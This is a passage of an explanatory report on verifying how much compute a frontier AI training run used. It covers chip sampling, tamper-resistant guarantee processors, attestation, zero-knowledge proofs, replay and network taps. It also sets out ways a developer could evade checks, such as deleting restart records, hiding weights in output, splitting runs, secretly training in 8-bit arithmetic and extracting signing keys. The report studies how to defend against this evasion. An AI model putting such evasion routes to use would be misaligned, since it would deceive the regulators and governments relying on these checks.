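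Using chips from several makers reduces reliance on any one of them. A verifier can replay random segments of the run on another company's hardware, and replaying 1% of the steps takes roughly 1% of the original computation. This could start on existing machines, though the software that gives identical results on different chips is slower. To convince a rival state, at least one of the makers has to be outside the other side's control, so NVIDIA and AMD, which are both American, would not be enough for a rival of the United States.

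Inspectors can also take chips apart and compare them with the approved design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing one device in a thousand, as part of a system that also puts cameras and representatives of each side in the factories. If 1,000 altered chips have entered production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 63%. For 100 altered chips, it is about 10%. Faking the record of a run on 12,500 servers would take an altered processor in each, and the sample would almost certainly include one. A spy who wants to steal a model may need only one altered chip, which the sample would probably miss. If the tests destroy the chips, a buyer needs about 0.1% more of them, and the laboratories and inspectors are an additional cost. Sampling can't reveal a back door in the approved design itself,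 because the chips would match that design.

The most ambitious proposal deals with the design. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a second processor to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that resists tampering. This "guarantee processor" monitors the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, and can make claims about what the chip has done that others can verify. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways for rival countries to agree on one:

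- They could review an existing design. This would be quickest, but makers of commercial chips are in a hurry to sell them and tend to spend too little time on security.
- They could design a new one together and justify every choice. Publishing a design is not enough by itself, because experts suspect the US National Security Agency of having hidden a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers.
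- Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Each side would then need to trust only its own processor, although both would have to trust the enclosure or put one enclosure inside another.

As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suppose that duplicating the parts raises the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. This is not an estimate from a working device. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much speed is lost by passing all the chip's traffic through a second processor.

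Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such on-chip mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. Work started at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and negotiations between rivals could easily delay it further. Ansari warns that by then chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few companies, which would make a common design harder to enforce.

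### Where a proof still depends on the vendor

The validity of a proof of training doesn't depend on the prover's chips. A chip maker could in theory rig the verifier's computer to accept false proofs, but checking takes so little work that the verifier can repeat it on computers with chips from several makers.

The secrecy of a zero-knowledge proof depends on the prover's machines, because they hold the weights, the data and all the intermediate values. A back door in those machines could leak these, no matter how little the proof itself reveals. The developer already takes this risk when it trains on the same chips, but proving may involve many more machines.

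The proof file could also leak hidden values. Commitments and the rest of a zero-knowledge proof hide their contents by mixing in secret random numbers. If a processor's random number generator always returned 4, as in Google's demonstration, anyone who knew this could test guesses about the hidden values. The developer can prevent this by combining random numbers from several independent sources, since the result is unpredictable if even one source is. The verifier should do the same when it picks which steps the developer must prove, because a developer who can predict the choice can cheat on the other steps.

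Sampled proofs may still leave the verifier relying on the chip maker, because of how network traffic is recorded. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose network taps, which the verifier has to trust to record traffic correctly and the developer has to trust not to copy secrets. Attested network cards could record the traffic instead, but NVIDIA makes network cards too, so the verifier might end up relying on the same company's signature.

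But taps are much simpler than GPUs. They only have to read the traffic, hash it and store the result. Two rival governments could each build one, place both on the same cable and compare the hashes. The developer would still want to inspect both devices for hidden transmitters.

### What would make a rival state accept the signature

Suppose an American developer wants to convince China that a training run on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs stayed below an agreed compute limit. China's inspectors could first count the chips and record their identities, so that China can reject reports from any other chips, including those in an imaginary data centre. China would also want to read the firmware's source code, build the firmware itself and check that its hash matches the one in the chips' reports.

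The firmware would then have to stay the same. Current chips accept any firmware their maker signs. A future chip could accept an update only if representatives of both countries had signed it, so that an order from the US government alone could not change the firmware. China would also want to take apart a random sample of the chips in the data centre.

Even then, the US government might have persuaded the makers to hide something that inspectors can't find. China would therefore need to replay random segments on hardware that it had supplied or examined, inside a cluster that both sides trusted. Replay would probably expose a developer that had trained well beyond the limit, even if NVIDIA and Intel had helped. China could then reasonably accept the two companies' signatures for the segments it didn't replay, but not as evidence that nobody had added a backdoor by altering a few steps.

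## What is realistic for attesting a frontier run

To replay random segments of a run on a trusted cluster, the verifier must be able to split the run into segments and repeat them. This is harder for the largest runs, which are also harder to attest and prove.

In an invented but plausible example, a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights for 100 days on 20,000 GPUs at two sites. Each token passes through only 100 billion of the weights. The developer pre-trains the model on 50 trillion tokens of text and then applies reinforcement learning. GPUs fail during the run, and the developer restarts from saved checkpoints.

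### What makes a frontier run hard to check

With eight GPUs to a server, the run occupies 2,500 servers, but the published timings for confidential training cover only one. The verifier also has to know that all these servers worked on the same run and that no other machines did. Otherwise the developer could connect unattested machines that do part of the work without recording it. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip check its neighbours' certificates, or that the controlling CPU list every chip in the signed record.

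The number of GPUs matters less to a proof than the size of each training step, which can be millions of tokens. Replay needs far fewer GPUs than the run did. The example model and its optimizer state take up about 16 terabytes, which fits on 128 GPUs with 180 gigabytes each. If each GPU sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, the 128 GPUs can repeat a step of 16 million tokens in about three minutes.

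A developer training across several sites can reduce traffic between them by letting each site train alone for a while and then merging the results. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, whose machines synchronised once every 38 minutes. Replay suits this arrangement fairly well, because a verifier can rerun one site's work between two merges. An attested record would have to branch and rejoin at each merge, and a proof would have to cover the merges as well. The developer could also leave a site out of its declaration. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model, as 58 separate jobs of about equal size.

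Attestation works easily for mixture-of-experts models, since the signature refers to whatever the program did. Replay is harder because small rounding differences can change which expert processes a token. If the model scores two experts at 0.5001 and 0.4999, rounding on a different GPU could reverse their order and send the token to the other expert, which would change the result by much more than the rounding error. The verifier would then need either exact replay or a looser tolerance. A zero-knowledge proof also has to cover the choice of experts.

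**Reinforcement learning** is the hardest part of a frontier run to attest. Baker and colleagues point out that a random data order, which guards against deliberately constructed batches, is incompatible with data that the model generates as it trains. The verifier instead has to check which version of the weights produced each attempt, with what seed and on what task, and how a program marked the answer.

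An attested record would therefore have to include the servers that generate and mark the attempts. A verifier can repeat the generation by replay, and Baker and colleagues think developers can control hardware randomness with little overhead when running a model. But if the model consulted a website during training, a verifier using either replay or a zero-knowledge proof would have to take the website's answer from the developer's log.

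**Restarts and faults.** After a crash, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint and loses the steps since then. It might also abandon a stretch of training because the results were getting worse. In both cases, the record includes steps that used computation but didn't affect the final weights. A developer that wanted to understate its compute could delete those steps from the record. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a count of the records it has signed, in storage where the count can only go up, so that a missing record could be detected.

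Even an honest developer will fail some checks. At the rate of undetected hardware errors given earlier, the example run would contain between 480 and 4,800 wrong numbers. The verifier therefore needs a way to respond to a failed check without accusing the developer. Baker and colleagues propose that it start by requesting clarification or a focused investigation, and reserve pauses and penalties for more serious cases.

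### Whether existing chips are good enough

Baker and colleagues, whose July 2025 working paper draws on 18 expert interviews, describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, combined with replay on trusted machines
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

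A complete version of any layer should be able to catch a violation alone, so a cheater would have to get past all six.

In the chip layer, secure boot keeps monitoring software in place on every machine. The developer declares which parts of memory will hold the weights and data, and the software logs what the machines do and signs the log to produce a workload certificate. The verifier can test the certificate later, inside a confidential computing environment or on a trusted cluster, and learn little more than whether the run passed. Confidential mode is optional during the run, so the developer could avoid its slowdown.

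Identifying the real weights is the difficult part. The software can't just hash the files that leave the cluster, because a developer could hide forbidden weights inside harmless-looking output. A limited version of these certificates already exists as open-source software, but Baker and colleagues list detecting weights hidden this way as an open problem.

The paper expresses doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. The same chip has to do both the training and the checking, so making it more secure may slow it down or delay its release. Nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The interposer attacks of autumn 2025, which came after the paper was published, make these doubts look well founded.

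Taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because a verifier can choose who supplies them and add them to existing machines. But a tap that captures everything a GPU sends would require changes to proprietary, very fast connections. A tap between servers is easier to build but captures less. Taps also conflict with confidential mode, which encrypts some of the traffic they need to read. To use both, the developer would have to share the keys or use confidential mode only for occasional tests.

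The layers that depend on people could start soonest, and they have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. But Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people a run needs.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about what governments could do quickly. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though they write in their own names. They agree that most technical methods need years of research, but argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. They also think one version of the flexHEG, the secure processor that monitors an AI chip, could probably be ready in less than two years and then added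 to existing chips.

They are particularly interested in limiting bandwidth, which would help a verifier rule out training on GPUs meant only to answer users' questions. Suppose 128 such GPUs produce 100,000 tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, that is 0.4 megabytes per second, so a connection limited to 1 megabyte per second would be enough, but sending one set of gradients for the trillion-weight model over it would take 23 days.

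Ansari is more sceptical of network limits and cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundred times less bandwidth. Even with that reduction, the exchange would take five and a half hours, so a tight limit might work for now. The limit would be much less convincing if new training methods cut bandwidth needs by another factor of a hundred.

Ansari's taxonomy from April 2026 rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. It lists physical inspection as deployable now, and attestation of a training workload and proof-of-training as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari uses "proof-of-training" mostly to mean replaying a recorded run. Ansari rates attestation a strong fit for a domestic regulator and replay a strong fit for a treaty, with reservations about each in the other setting.

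The low rating for attestation rests partly on an older report that confidential GPUs could not work together. Tests on eight GPUs have since made that report out of date, and working prototypes such as PAL\*M exist for small runs. The rating still seems fair for a run on 2,500 servers. The ratings are Ansari's own judgement, not a survey of experts.

The estimate of "less than two years" and Ansari's six to eight years or more for treaty verification differ partly because they cover different work. The shorter estimate covers designing and testing one device that fits existing chips, while the longer one includes the time it takes for new chips to spread. A regulator checking one developer could benefit from the first device well before a treaty could rely on such devices everywhere.

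Gloria Z argues for existing TEEs on commercial grounds. AI companies already pay for attested services because customers want privacy, and an auditor could use much the same process to check what software is running. She considers most of the security problems fixable, but sees no settled way to trust the chip makers' keys or to rule out undeclared work in part of a data centre. She also concedes that companies gain little from making their systems withstand attacks by a state. Her argument is strongest for services that run finished models, because those are what customers are buying.

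Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology. They doubt that commercial security modules can serve as the permanent standard, partly because makers build them so tightly into their own processors that other companies couldn't easily copy them. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could supply the logic, but the enclosure around it would probably need new work, because engineers can't prove a physical barrier correct as they sometimes can with software.

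### Who would ask for this evidence

The compute rules that Ansari reviewed, including the EU's AI Act, don't require attestation and rely on developers' own figures. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs and on clusters that exceeded both $10^{20}$ operations per second and a networking threshold. The example's 20,000 GPUs, at $10^{15}$ operations per second each, would have reached a fifth of that computing threshold. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that reporting is workable, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company had something to hide. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

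Ansari advises legislators not to require technical proof before it exists, because an unenforceable rule damages the regulator's credibility. The taxonomy also describes a four-level scheme for AI audits. The highest level includes hardware attestation, short-notice inspections and destructive tests on sample chips, but the scheme's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

Rival governments have the strongest reason to demand more than a report. Baker and colleagues argue that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it can't check that others are doing the same. Yet they found only modest funding for developing the tools, with $4.1 million in grants for flexHEGs in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. They also describe a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined in which the UK institute used confidential computing to evaluate models'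 properties, but not their training.

### Staying under a compute limit

Suppose the regulator sets a limit of $10^{26}$ operations, and the developer of the example model has to show that its run stayed below it. Some researchers Ansari cites would raise the European threshold to this level.

By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Generating a token takes only the forward pass. If the model produced 20 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning and then trained on all of them, the total is

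$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 7 \times 10^{13} + 2 \times 10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 4.6 \times 10^{25}$$

This counts only the 100 billion weights that each token uses. Counting all one trillion would give $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ and put the developer over the limit, so the rule has to specify which weights count. It should also specify whether to include generation, abandoned branches and any earlier run that supplied the starting weights.

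The regulator can start by calculating the most computation the hardware could have done. At $10^{15}$ operations per second each, 20,000 GPUs could do at most $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 100 days. The developer says it used 27% of that capacity, and it would have had to use 58% to exceed the limit. If the regulator can establish that nobody could use more than 50% of this cluster's capacity to train this kind of model, it can conclude that the run stayed within the limit without examining any training steps.

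Such a ceiling is hard to establish. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task and software. The regulator could compare the run with similar ones or model the hardware in detail, but it also has to know which number format the developer used. GPUs typically do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If the figure of $10^{15}$ is for 16-bit arithmetic and the developer secretly trained in 8 bits, using 29% of the higher capacity would be enough to break the limit.

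A power meter narrows the range but doesn't give an exact count of operations. To save memory, developers often recalculate part of the forward pass during the backward pass. If this developer recalculated all of it, its GPUs would perform about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and an honest run would look 30% larger than declared. Weather can also affect training speed, which varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3. H100s have built-in counters for operations, but engineers designed these for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against an adversary.

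If every server took part, attestation could confirm the number format, the number of experts per token and the number of steps. It would catch a developer that had only misreported its settings. But a developer that extracted keys from its servers could sign any total, and the regulator would again depend on the chip count and the meters.

Replay suits this question well, because exceeding the limit means doing more than twice the declared computation. If the developer spread the extra training over the whole run, replaying a few random segments would probably expose it. If it put all the extra training into one segment, the weights would probably move much further there than in neighbouring segments. Baker and colleagues list a test for such jumps that takes little compute, so the verifier can apply it to every checkpoint. They also list a test of whether each checkpoint has memorized its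 most recent training data. These tests are heuristics, and a developer that designed its data carefully might still pass.

Repeating 100 steps of pre-training on 128 GPUs would take about five hours of computation and cost roughly $1,300 at $2 per GPU-hour. Preparing the isolated cluster and adapting the software would cost much more.

Sampled proofs would let the regulator answer the same question without a trusted cluster. If network taps let the regulator sample from the steps that took place, six random checks would have about a 99% chance of exposing a developer that had done 2.2 times the declared work. But nobody has implemented the protocol, and its designers' 36-month estimate covers pre-training of dense models, not this run.

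| Method | Possible now | Needs new engineering | Needs new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and hours | Inspections, power meters and a rough upper limit | A reliable estimate of the highest possible utilisation | Operation counters that the owner can't alter |
| Attestation | Signed records from single servers, and dated hashes of settings, data and checkpoints | Confidential mode across thousands of servers, and records that follow every restart and branch | Memory protection that defeats interposers |
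| Sampled proofs | Commitments to data and settings, and proofs for small models | Proofs of large training steps, including expert choices and reinforcement learning, plus network taps | None in principle, though faster proving hardware would help |
| Replay | Repeating selected steps on an isolated cluster, with inspectors present | Exact results from large runs, tests for designed data, and a cluster both sides trust | None |

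A developer that knows about the limit in advance can make all this easier by using fewer GPUs. About 11,500 GPUs with a top speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second each can't reach $10^{26}$ operations in 100 days. The regulator would only have to count the chips, confirm their top speed in every number format the developer could have used, and make sure that no other machines contributed to the run.
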